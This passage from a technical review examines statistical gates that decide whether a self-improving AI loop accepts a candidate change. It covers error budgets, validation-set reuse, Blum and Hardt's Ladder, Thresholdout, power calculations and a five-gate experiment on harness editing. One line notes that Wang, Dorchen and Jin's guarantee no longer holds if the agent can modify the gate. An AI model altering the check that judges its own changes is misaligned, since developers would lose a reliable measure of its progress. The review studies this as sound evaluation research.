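3. The expected contribution of each round is at most α/(R + 1), exactly the amount that the gate subtracts from the budget. These amounts add up to at most q, so the false evolution rate is at most q.

The same reasoning holds if the operator stops the run early because of the results so far.

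A language model allocates the budget across rounds. Before each validation, it reads the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds and returns a multiplier for the equal share. A multiplier of 3 in the first round would raise the level from 0.01 to 0.03 and leave 0.27 for the other 29 rounds. Poorly chosen multipliers can waste budget on weak candidates, but the guarantee still holds because the gate fixes the level before the new results are available and never lets it exceed the remaining budget.

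The first step of the proof depends on a correction for reused validation items. TRUST draws up to 40 items per round from a pool of 200 and returns them afterwards. The proposer learns from earlier results, so a new candidate may do better on items that have appeared before than on fresh ones. The gate therefore requires a higher score when the next item is likely to be a repeat. Gao and colleagues convert each difference D, which runs from −1 to 1, into a score Y = (1 + D)/2. With ε = 0.10, a candidate at the edge of acceptability has an average Y of 0.45. The gate raises this break-even value by β times the probability that the next item is a repeat. They set β to 0.01, which raises the break-even value of D by 2 percentage points when every item is a repeat.

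The proof assumes that this allowance, β, is large enough that an unacceptable candidate never averages more than 0.45 + β on reused items. Gao and colleagues do not show how to estimate β from data, and the right value depends on how much the proposer learns about individual items. After five rounds of 40 items, about two-thirds of the pool will have appeared at least once. In Hu and Tang's loops, which reused 256 items, the final validation scores overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. This overstatement built up over a whole run, so it is not directly comparable with β, but it suggests that an allowance of 2 points may not always be enough.

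A further theorem shows that the share of improving candidates that TRUST accepts approaches 100% as the samples grow. This requires, among other conditions, that the tolerance is above zero and that the fraction of the pool used per round shrinks toward zero. The experiments used up to a fifth of the pool per round, far from that limit. Another theorem gives a lower bound on the final gain. With enough data, the bound includes nearly all the gains from improving candidates, minus an allowance for accepted losses. More data do not remove losses within the tolerance, so the guarantee still allows several accepted changes that each lose almost 10 points.

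### How much control a loop needs

Wu and colleagues defend familywise control on the grounds that acceptance is permanent. They argue that a mistake in ordinary testing affects only that test, whereas an accepted edit becomes part of the system and affects every later round. This argument is weaker when bad changes can be found and undone later, as they can in many loops. The best agents in Prime Intellect's experiment retested earlier changes and dropped those that no longer helped, and Stockfish's maintainers revert patches that turn out to have passed the wrong test.

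Gao and colleagues object that familywise control blocks useful changes. In their experiments, two gates modelled on the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in 60 runs. But much of this strictness comes from the confidence bounds rather than from familywise control. With 40 validation items, Hoeffding's inequality requires a lead of 32 points in the first round, even with the gates' generous budget of 0.5. For answers scored as right or wrong, an exact paired test with the same budget would have been much easier to pass.

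ZayxShawn defends controlling the error rate only for each candidate on the grounds that the expected number of false acceptances then grows by at most α per useless candidate, far more slowly than under a greedy gate. ZayxShawn also argues that corrections such as Bonferroni require knowing the number of tests in advance, which is impossible in an open-ended loop. That is true of dividing the error budget into equal shares, but shares of 6δ/(π²t²) and SEA's schedule avoid the problem. The loss of power is a stronger objection to dividing the budget. In the PACE experiments, the gate with a divided budget missed the planted improvement.

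The protection each approach gives depends on both the number of false acceptances and the damage they do. In the earlier example where every proposal makes the system 1 point worse, a greedy gate loses about 8 points over 20 rounds. With the same standard error of 4 points, a gate that tests each candidate at 5% loses about 0.6 points, and one that divides a budget of 0.10 equally among the 20 rounds loses about 0.05. Dividing the budget reduces the loss by roughly half a point but raises the lead a candidate needs from 6.6 to 10.3 points, which is not worthwhile in a run of this length if real improvements of 5 to 10 points are available.

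Harmful changes can add up to a large loss over a long run. Under the same assumptions, a gate that tests at 5% loses at most about 0.03 points per round on average, however bad the proposer's candidates are, because much worse ones rarely pass. The maximum average loss is therefore about 3 points over 100 rounds but 23 over 700, roughly the number of changes that Karpathy's agent tried in two days. A loop on that scale needs a limit on the total error, unless later checks remove bad changes. Familywise control makes most sense where a single bad acceptance could do serious damage, as in a medical system, and would be hard to detect or reverse. Where mistakes are easy to undo, limiting the share of acceptances that are false allows more progress.

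## What if every candidate is judged on the same validation data?

Dividing an error budget among tests works only if each test keeps its stated error rate. Fresh questions in every round ensure this, because they cannot have influenced the candidate. But most loops reuse one validation set, and the proposer reads earlier scores before it writes the next candidate, so the candidate depends on the questions used to test it. A test at the 5% level can then err far more often than 5% of the time, even after a correction for the number of tests. The guarantees of SAGE and PACE cover only single comparisons. TRUST includes an allowance for repeated questions, but nobody yet knows how to set it.

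Testing many candidates is a separate problem from reusing the same data. If a developer writes down 100 candidates before seeing any results, the Bonferroni correction stays valid even when all 100 are tested on the same questions. It fails once results on those questions shape later candidates. Statisticians call the study of this problem adaptive data analysis. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that a method can be reliable for any earlier results fixed in advance and still lose its guarantee when those results came from the same data.

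### A high score from random guesses

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) use a "boosting attack" to show how large the error can become. They designed it for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit lists of answers and see each list's score. Suppose the validation set has 100 yes-or-no questions and the attacker knows nothing about them.

1. Submit 100 random lists of answers and record the scores.
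2. Keep the lists that got at least 50 answers right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

The final list gets about 71 of the 100 questions right on average. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, also uses the low-scoring lists by reversing all their answers, which raises the expected score to 79. On new questions, the list is still right only half the time.

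Against an incumbent that also guesses and gets 50 right, a typical record for the 79-point list would be 39 wins and 11 losses, for which the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00005. A Bonferroni correction for all 101 submissions lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0005, and the list still passes easily. But the correction counts only the submissions made. The attacker used each of the first 100 scores to decide whether to keep or reverse a list, so the last submission could have taken up to 2¹⁰⁰ forms, and the attacker chose the one that suited these questions.

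With k submissions and n questions, the inflation grows as √(k/n), as long as k is no larger than n. For models fixed in advance, the largest error grows only as √((log k)/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the inflation by 10, but multiplies the largest error for models fixed in advance by only 1.4.

Some proposers merge several edits because each scored slightly higher. This also adds up small chance gains, though it is milder than submitting random answers, which no sensible proposer does.

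### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell the entrant less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this:

1. Fix a step η, such as 5 points.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden answers.
3. If the score beats the announced best by more than η, announce it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. It becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise, announce the old best again.

An entrant whose submission falls short learns only that it did. In the boosting attack, most random lists now give the attacker no information, and each success makes the next one less likely.

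The proof counts how many different histories of announced scores an entrant could see. Take 1,000 submissions on 10,000 questions. If the organiser reveals every exact score, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible histories. With a step of 5 points, the announced score can rise only about 20 times, so a history consists of the rounds in which it rose and the values it reached. There are at most about 10¹⁰⁸ such histories, and because each submission depends only on the history so far, no more than that many different models could be submitted. A Bonferroni correction can cover all of them because the chance of a large error for any one model falls exponentially with the number of questions.

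The resulting bound says that the announced score is off by more than ε + η with probability at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1).

The error here is the gap between the announced score and the true score of the best model submitted so far. With a well-chosen step, the error after k submissions on n questions is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. For 10,000 questions, a step of 5 points and 95% confidence, the bound is about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 after a million.

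These worst-case limits are wide. If the entrant had fixed the same 1,000 models in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of 2.3 points. With the 100 questions of the running example, even the best choice of step leaves a possible error of about 80 points, which makes the guarantee useless. The guarantee also covers only the score of the best model so far. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models. The Ladder avoids this obstacle because it doesn't try to score them all.

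In an improvement loop, the proposer takes the entrant's place. The gate can apply the Ladder by withholding the scores of rejected candidates, but then the proposer can't tell whether a rejected candidate was nearly good enough or much worse. Many agents also read the individual validation questions that the incumbent got wrong, which reveals far more than a score does. They could read the incumbent's mistakes on the training data instead.

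### A step of one standard error

A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version without one. It reports a new best if the gain exceeds one paired standard error, the s/√n of the paired t-test. A normally distributed value exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation 16% of the time, and they put the significance level at roughly 0.15, about three times as lenient as the usual 0.05.

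In the running example, the candidate's lead and s/√n are both exactly 4 points, so the candidate just misses. It would pass with 11 wins and 5 losses. A candidate only as good as the current model would win at least 11 of the 16 discordant pairs 10.5% of the time, whereas the greedy gate would accept it 40% of the time.

Blum and Hardt describe this use of a significance test as heuristic. The candidates depend on earlier results from the same data, and the rule doesn't correct for repeated tests. Zheng shows that an attacker can exploit the rule. The attacker submits a list of answers with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, then swaps one 1 with one 0 in each later submission. A swap that corrects both answers gains 2/n, with a standard error of about 1.4/n, so it passes. The attacker keeps that swap and tries another. The rule in effect accepts two wins and no losses as sufficient evidence, although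 the exact test gives a p-value of 0.25 for that record.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting when the validation set is small.

Blum and Hardt tried the version without a fixed step on real entries to a photo-quality prediction competition on Kaggle, which hosts such competitions. Kaggle scored the public leaderboard on 3,600 test examples and kept the other 8,400 private for the final ranking. They recomputed both leaderboards from 1,785 submissions. Among the top ten, two entries changed places on the private leaderboard and three on the public one. In paired tests on the private data with a Bonferroni correction, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader.

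The Ladder therefore did little harm in ordinary use, but the competition could not show a benefit because there was hardly any overfitting to prevent on its leaderboard.

### Simpler and shakier ladders

Zheng points out that rounding makes the step unnecessary. An organiser can display each entrant's best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. The displayed score then changes only when the entrant beats it by at least half of η.

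The number of questions needed grows with the cube of the precision. Zheng's rule of thumb is 1,000 questions for a precision of 10 points and a million for 1 point, but this leaves out logarithms and constants. For 1,000 submissions at a precision of 10 points, the accompanying theorem requires more than 17,000 questions to give 95% confidence.

The protection also weakens if one person uses several accounts, because each account gets its own announcements. The bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, and an entrant who opens a new account for every submission sees a score each time, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Several agents that share notes but have separate records of the best score would have the same advantage, so they should all be compared against a single announced best.

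*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes another way to get more feedback. The attacker finds some questions whose answers are nearly certain, deliberately answers them wrong at first, and then corrects a few at a time. Each correction lifts the score enough to trigger an announcement, which also reveals how well the random answers to the other questions did.

Hardt's "shaky ladder" adds random noise both to the comparison with the old best and to the score it announces. The worst-case error then shrinks roughly as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). For n = 10,000 questions, these rates give 0.025 and 0.046, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Hardt also proves that no leaderboard's worst-case error can shrink faster than n^(−1/3) if it always announces a score close to the measured one.

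In simulations, noise three times as large as the sampling error of a random submission's score mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack. On 100 yes-or-no questions, that noise would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, which would make a gate nearly useless for detecting a 4-point gain.

### Fresh questions and noisy answers

Drawing new questions in every round removes the problem, provided the proposer never sees them before the test. If questions are scarce, however, each comparison becomes less precise. With a fixed stock of 2,000 questions split across 20 rounds, each comparison gets 100 questions and, at the disagreement rate of the running example, has a standard error of 4 points. Reusing all 2,000 in every round would lower it to 0.9 points. The developer has to weigh the known loss of precision from splitting the questions against the unknown amount of inflation from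 reusing them.

Dwork and colleagues propose a middle course, a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to the training data but can reach the holdout data only through this procedure:

1. Set a threshold, such as 1 point, and a budget for the number of times the holdout may reveal overfitting.
2. For each model, compare its score on the training data with its score on the holdout data.
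3. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, return the training score.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout score plus fresh noise, and subtract one from the budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst who does not overfit learns only that the training score was about right. The noise limits how much any single holdout example can affect an answer, a property known as differential privacy. The analyst therefore cannot learn enough about individual examples to tailor a model to them.

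The number of models the holdout can check grows exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as few of the models overfit. But the constants are so large that the published theorem requires about 14 million holdout examples to guarantee answers to within 10 points for 100 models, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence. The proof isn't designed to keep the constants small, and much smaller sets may work in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

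### Telling the developer only yes or no

Hospitals rarely have millions of labelled cases. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) look for a method that works with only hundreds of them. The team came from the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was considering how to let manufacturers update medical software while keeping it safe.

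Their procedures reveal only whether each candidate is approved. The developer's next candidate can depend on that answer, so the possible candidates form a tree that splits in two after each test. Fifteen rounds allow 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible tests, although the developer performs only 15 of them. Controlling the chance of any error across the whole tree makes the result valid whichever path the developer takes. Splitting a 10% error allowance equally among all the possible tests would give each a significance level of only about 0.000003.

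Feng and colleagues recover much of the lost power in three ways:

- **Recycling.** When the gate approves a candidate, later tests inherit that test's share of the budget. This is safe because a correct approval has used up none of the permitted error, while after a wrong one the run already counts as a failure.
- **Correlation between candidates.** Successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing ten of them carries less risk than testing ten unrelated models. The gate can relax its thresholds accordingly.
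- **A plan written in advance.** The developer specifies exactly how a hypothetical series of updates would arise, such as by retraining on each new batch of patients. The gate never reports results for these models, but the more closely the real candidates resemble them, the less it needs to correct.

In one simulation, a developer tried to overfit a set of 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. Over 50 rounds, a gate that tested each candidate at the 10% level without correction approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. On average, it certified a gain of at least 0.02 in the area under the ROC curve, while the true area had fallen by 0.025. The corrected procedures all kept the error rate at the intended 10%.

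The experiment shows that the uncorrected gate fails, but the 75% figure does not isolate the effect of reuse or show how much of the failure comes from adaptive choices. Fifty independent tests of equally good candidates at this significance level would produce at least one false acceptance more than 99% of the time. The simulated rate was lower because the candidates were actually worse and all faced the same cases.

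In a second simulation, the developer retrained honestly on new data and submitted up to 15 updates to a test set of 800 cases. The plain Bonferroni correction approved an average of two updates. The average rose to 4.5 with recycling, to 5 after allowing for correlation, and to 5.5 after adding the written plan. The final model had an area under the curve of 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with Bonferroni.

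Feng and colleagues then applied the procedures to intensive care records, using a model that predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. They first trained it on 40 admissions, retrained it as more arrived, and used 500 other admissions as the reusable test set. An update passed only if it improved the area under the curve and kept its average predicted risk within 5 percentage points of the observed rate. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the differences were smaller because most of the improvement came early.

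### Limiting which models the loop can reach

The methods so far limit what the proposer learns. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, instead limit what it can build. Their two-gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these checks:

- The validation error falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for chance and τ is the smallest gain worth having.
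- The new model belongs to a family that the developer fixed before seeing the validation data, and the family's capacity is below a set limit.

A model family's capacity can be measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. A family with a low VC dimension cannot fit arbitrary noise, so with high probability the validation errors of all its models are simultaneously within ε of their true errors. The measured errors of the incumbent and the candidate may each be off by ε, so a measured gain of 2ε + τ ensures a true gain of at least τ. This holds for any number of rounds and however much the proposer adapts to the validation results, because the bound already covers every model it could choose.

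The required lead can be large. The allowance ε is proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where K is the capacity limit, δ is the permitted failure rate and n is the number of validation questions. With a capacity limit of 10, 10,000 questions and a constant of 1, a candidate must lead by 7 points at 95% confidence. With only 100 questions, it must lead by 72 points.

The simplest capped family is a list. If a developer lists 1,000 prompts in advance and restricts the loop to them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a required lead of 4.6 points on 10,000 questions. No such list exists when a language model can write any prompt, and nobody has a good measure of capacity for agents that change their prompts, tools and code together. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge this, and they present a theory but no experiments. They also note that the guarantee no longer holds if the agent can modify the gate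 or if the developer uses the validation results to set the limits.

### BRIDGE: one part chooses, another judges

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of choosing a single update from many candidates on one set of labelled data. By default, it fits its models on 630 examples and divides another 1,800 into three parts. The candidates are different decision thresholds and weighted mixtures of the models, and there are 173 of them in a two-class task.

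1. Choose the best candidate on two of the three parts, and compare it with the incumbent on the third.
2. Repeat this so that each part serves once as judge, and pool the results.
3. Resample the pooled results 20,000 times and find the fifth percentile of the gain.
4. If this exceeds 0.005 on the chosen measure, choose the best candidate on all 1,800 examples and put it into use. Otherwise, keep the incumbent.

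This arrangement, called cross-fitting, uses every example for both choosing and judging, but never for the same candidate. Because the final selection is repeated on all the data, the deployed model may differ from the models whose results led to the approval. The fifth percentile is therefore a decision score, not a confidence bound for the deployed model.

Sunaryono checked each accepted update on a separate set of examples and counted it as a false improvement if it scored no higher than the incumbent there. The table shows the share of accepted updates that were false improvements. The simple holdout method uses two thirds of the 1,800 examples to choose a candidate and the rest to judge it.

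| Data | Any higher score | Simple holdout | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 14 further datasets | 25.6% | not run | 1.0% |

A simple holdout protects about as well as BRIDGE does, but cross-fitting wastes less data, and BRIDGE accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates as two versions of the holdout. Of the design's three components, which include separating the data, requiring the fifth percentile to be positive reduced false improvements most on its own in four of the five collections and tied for first on the clinical tasks.

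The retrospective clinical trial of the method used records from six sources, including mammography, intensive care and national health surveys, with 200 decisions on each of 12 tasks. The measure was net benefit, with one true positive worth four false positives. BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates, and none was a false improvement.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because all 453 false improvements under the greedy rule came from two survey programmes, and the difference between the rules across the six sources was not significant (p = 0.17). The run was also a second attempt, using a new measure after the first attempt failed one of its preset criteria on the same tasks. On balanced accuracy, the other main measure, the greedy rule was wrong only 0.3% of the time, so BRIDGE had almost no errors to prevent.

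The accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged per 1,000 from 98 to 386, adding 91 true positives and 197 false positives. Under the chosen weighting, this is a net gain equivalent to about 42 true positives. Part of the gain came from correcting the incumbent, whose decision threshold of 0.5 did not suit that weighting.

BRIDGE evaluates one update at a time, and each trial started afresh. If it were run for 50 rounds in a loop on the same 1,800 examples, later candidates would again depend on the data used to judge them. Cross-fitting removes the bias from choosing the best of 173 candidates in one round, but it doesn't stop information from leaking between rounds.

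### How much harm reuse does in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused a few standard test sets for years, and theory suggested that this should have badly inflated their results. In 2019, Recht and colleagues published results on newly built test sets for two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images, and adaptive overfitting explained little of it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the ImageNet models ranked in nearly the same order on the new images.

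Kaggle allows a cleaner check, because its public and private test sets come from the same source. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two sets in a 2019 study of about a hundred competitions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which proposes a way to estimate overfitting to test data, summarises the result as little evidence of substantial overfitting. Results are similar for the automatic tuning of training settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that in about 40% of runs, further tuning ended with settings that did worse on new data than earlier ones, while the other 60% or so showed no such loss.

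The mild results have several plausible explanations. Popular test sets are large. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so chance differences between their scores are smaller. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model scores well above the previous best are already following something like the Ladder.

The exceptions matter for small or heavily used sets. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, though it picked them for those gaps. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles for AI systems. By 2024 the contest's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. If those scores came from 10,000 independent systems that each truly solve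 30% of such tasks, the luckiest would score about 48%. Real entries resemble one another, so the inflation was probably smaller, but nobody has reported its size.

Hu and Tang provide the most direct evidence for language-model agents. Their loops reused one validation set throughout, and the final scores on it were well above accuracy on separate questions, especially with the smallest sets. Some of this gap comes from picking the luckiest candidate, which would happen even without adaptation, but the gap is still much larger than one would expect from the benchmark studies.

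The two bodies of evidence are compatible. The 2019 studies mostly compared models that differed by many points on thousands of examples, and such a ranking can hold even if many of the small steps between models were luck. A gate must evaluate those small steps one at a time, often on fewer than 100 questions, for a proposer that may see every result. Developers can measure how much their own loop inflates scores by holding back a second set of questions, as Kaggle does, and scoring only the first and last versions on it. If the gain there is much smaller than on the validation set, developers should use new questions or show the proposer less.

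## What does caution cost when validation data are small?

When the validation set has few questions, a strict gate rejects most real improvements. If the candidate in the running example really is 4 points better than the incumbent, it passes a 5% test on 16 discordant pairs only 22% of the time. A candidate 8 points better would pass 63% of the time, and one 2 points better only 10%.

### How many questions a real gain needs

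Planners usually aim for 80% power. For a one-sided 5% test, the number of questions this takes is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × D/d², or about 6.2 × D/d²,

where d is the true gain and D is the share of questions that only one of the two versions gets right. The 1.645 is the cut-off for the 5% level, and the 0.84 raises the power from 50% to 80%. A gain of 4 points with 16% disagreement takes roughly 600 questions, six times as many as the example has.

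| True gain (points) | Questions if the versions disagree on 16% | Questions if disagreement is four times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150 | 310 |
| 4 | 620 | 620 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 9,900 | 2,500 |

If the old and new models disagree on the same share of questions, halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. The number grows more slowly if smaller edits also change fewer answers, as in the last column. An edit that gains 1 point by fixing a few answers and breaking almost none is much easier to confirm than one that changes a sixth of the answers for the same net gain.

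Testing several edits together can save questions. At 16% disagreement, testing four edits worth 1 point each would take about 9,900 questions per edit, but testing them as a bundle worth 4 points would take about 620 in total. But a bundle can include a useless or harmful edit along with the good ones.

For AI agents, the number of runs matters as well as the number of tasks. The estimate of 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain is based on the median noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The same formula gives 2 runs for their steadiest set-up (0.7 points) and 13 for their noisiest (1.8 points).

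*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) derives a minimum expected number of runs for any procedure that keeps the chance of a false acceptance at or below one in eight and accepts a real improvement at least half the time. This minimum holds for any choice of tasks, test statistic and stopping rule.

Low power also makes rejections hard to interpret. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-training methods, recommends stating the power whenever a comparison finds no difference. Two of the methods it audited differed by 12.5 percentage points on one measure, and detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 249 recorded events per method. In the running example, a useful log entry would be "rejected, with 22% power to detect a 4-point gain".

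### Most acceptances can still be false

Low power also makes the acceptances less trustworthy, because false acceptances continue at nearly the same rate while true ones become rare. Suppose one candidate in ten is truly 4 points better and the rest are exactly as good as the incumbent. With 16 discordant pairs each, 1,000 candidates would give these results on average:

| | 5% test | Greedy gate |
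|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 100 real improvements | 22 | 78 |
| Accepted, of 900 equally good candidates | 35 | 362 |
| Share of acceptances that are false | 61% | 82% |

So more than half of the changes that pass a 5% test are useless. With 100 discordant pairs, or about 625 questions, that share falls to about a third. More questions can't reduce it much further, because even a gate that accepted every real improvement would also accept 45 useless candidates for every 100 good ones if its false-positive rate were the full 5%. A better proposer helps more, since if half of its candidates were real improvements, only 15% of acceptances would be false, even on the original 100 questions.

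The false acceptances in this example do no harm, since those candidates are as good as the incumbent. If gains add up, the greedy gate does better, gaining about 31 points per 100 candidates compared with 9 for the test. But if the other nine in ten candidates are each 2 points worse than the incumbent, the greedy gate loses about 9 points per 100 candidates, while the test gains about 7. The loss from caution therefore depends heavily on how bad the typical useless candidate is.

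### Exaggerated gains

To pass the test, a candidate needs 12 wins in 16 discordant pairs, which is a measured gain of 8 points. If its true gain is 4 points, the gain logged when it passes is at least twice the true one. Such a candidate's measured gain averages 9.2 points when it passes the test, but would average 5.5 under the greedy gate, which also accepts it on less lucky draws.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this overstatement a Type M (magnitude) error and call its factor the exaggeration ratio. They recommend calculating the ratio for noisy studies with small samples, along with the chance that a significant result has the wrong sign. By their figures, a two-sided 5% test has 50% power when the true effect is two standard errors from zero, but only 17% when it is one standard error from zero, as in the running example.

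The calculation requires an assumed true gain, and critics have questioned how much such calculations add. *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) accepts that an observed mean can exaggerate a value already known on good evidence, but argues that this differs from analysing a result by its power. If the accepted candidate's true gain were 9 points, a measured gain of 9 would not be an exaggeration. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, reports with some surprise that Gelman himself now sees these calculations as mainly rhetorical and would not use them in practice.

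The assumption is easier to justify in an improvement loop than in most single studies, because the loop can keep a record of how earlier candidates performed on separate questions. If one candidate in ten were a real improvement, the average gain logged per accepted change would be 8.9 points under the test, compared with a true average of 1.6. Under the greedy gate, the logged average would be 4.2 points and the true average 0.7, so both logs would overstate progress about sixfold.

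### Strict promises and the labels they require

Software teams often run automatic tests on every change before merging it, a practice called continuous integration. A team that treats models the same way may want more than a significant result, such as 99.9% confidence that the measured gain exceeds the true gain by less than one point. Getting that confidence from Hoeffding's inequality takes about 138,000 questions.

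Far fewer questions are enough if the old and new models rarely disagree. If their answers differ on at most 10% of questions, the variance of the difference is at most 0.1. With that limit, Bernstein's inequality requires about 14,300 questions. Measuring how often the answers differ takes no labels.

The team also needs labels only where the answers differ, because questions with matching answers can't count as wins or losses. So about 1,400 labels would be enough for the 14,300 questions, or 1% of the original number. This matters most when labels are expensive, as when a radiologist has to read each scan. It saves little for a coding agent that automatic tests can grade, because the main cost there is running the agent.

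### Five gates on the same tasks

Gao and colleagues measured the downside of caution by running TRUST and four other gates in the same improvement loop. The loop edited a harness, which is the instructions, memory, choice of context and workflow around a fixed language model. They used two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and three benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles; DROP, which tests reasoning about a passage; and APPS, a set of programming problems. For each of the six pairs of model and benchmark, they ran each gate five times with different seeds, for 30 rounds per run.

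Each round used up to 40 of the 200 validation examples, and another 300 examples served only for the final measurements. An accepted change counted as false if the score on those 300 did not rise. The other gates were the greedy gate, PACE, and two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), one with Hoeffding's inequality and one with the empirical Bernstein bound. These are averages over the six settings:

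| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were false | Improving candidates accepted | Largest fall during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% | 0.05 |

SGM's perfect record on false acceptances means little, because a run that accepts nothing counts as 0% false. Its bounds require a far larger lead than a typical edit can produce. Even with 100 questions per round and an error budget of 0.10 split equally over 30 rounds, Hoeffding's inequality would require a lead of √(2 ln 300/100), or about 34 points. This experiment uses a larger budget but only 40 questions, and the required lead rises from 32 points in the first round to 52 in the last. The Bernstein version is even stricter at this size, because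 its allowance for estimating the variance is about 33 points in the first round, before the variance itself is added.

PACE and TRUST do not differ meaningfully in false acceptances. Judging by the averages and standard errors, only one of PACE's 30 runs contained any false acceptance, and only two of TRUST's did. Both clearly differ from the greedy gate, which had a false share of at least 35% in every setting.

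The share of improving candidates accepted makes the statistical gates look worse than they are. A candidate counted as improving if its score on the 300 test examples rose at all, which would often happen by luck even if the candidate was useless. The 86% of candidates counted as improving that TRUST missed must therefore include some with no real gain.

### Why the greedy gate finished so close

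The greedy gate ended only 1.2 points behind TRUST and 1.2 points ahead of PACE, although nearly half of its accepted changes were false. Its position varied by setting:

| Final gain (points) | Greedy | PACE | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 |
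| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 |

If the runs are independent, the 1.2-point difference between TRUST and the greedy gate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the experiment does not establish which gate ends higher. TRUST's 2.4-point lead over PACE is more convincing because it is about 2.6 standard errors and held in all six settings.

Part of the explanation is that the experiment had large, easy gains to find. Gao and colleagues planted weaknesses in the starting harness. On HotpotQA, for example, the harness included an instruction to answer with the first article title shown and ignore the rest. Fixing such an instruction produces a gain large enough for even a strict test to detect on 40 questions. SGM's Hoeffding version accepted three changes, and the reported averages imply that each gained about 27 to 29 points. TRUST gained 27.7 and 26.5 points over whole runs in the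 same two settings. When one repair supplies nearly all the available gain, a gate can reject almost every other change without losing much improvement.

The greedy gate also accepted many smaller improvements, which partly offset its mistakes. It gained faster at first and would have finished ahead in a shorter run. TRUST overtook it only in later rounds, when little room for improvement remained and harmful changes eroded the greedy gate's earlier gains.

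A single mistake can still lower test scores substantially. In round 17 of one APPS run, the proposer changed the agent's stopping rule from stopping at the first program that could be parsed to stopping once a program passed the first example in the problem. On the 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the change. On the 300 test problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. An exact test on four wins and two losses gives a p-value of 0.34, so any ordinary significance test would have rejected the change.

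With even less data, the greedy gate's gains can disappear entirely. Gao and colleagues also ran it on HotpotQA with only 20 examples, using the same ones to propose and validate changes. The validation score rose by 24.4 points, but the gain on 100 test questions peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by round 10 the agent was 2.2 points worse than at the start.

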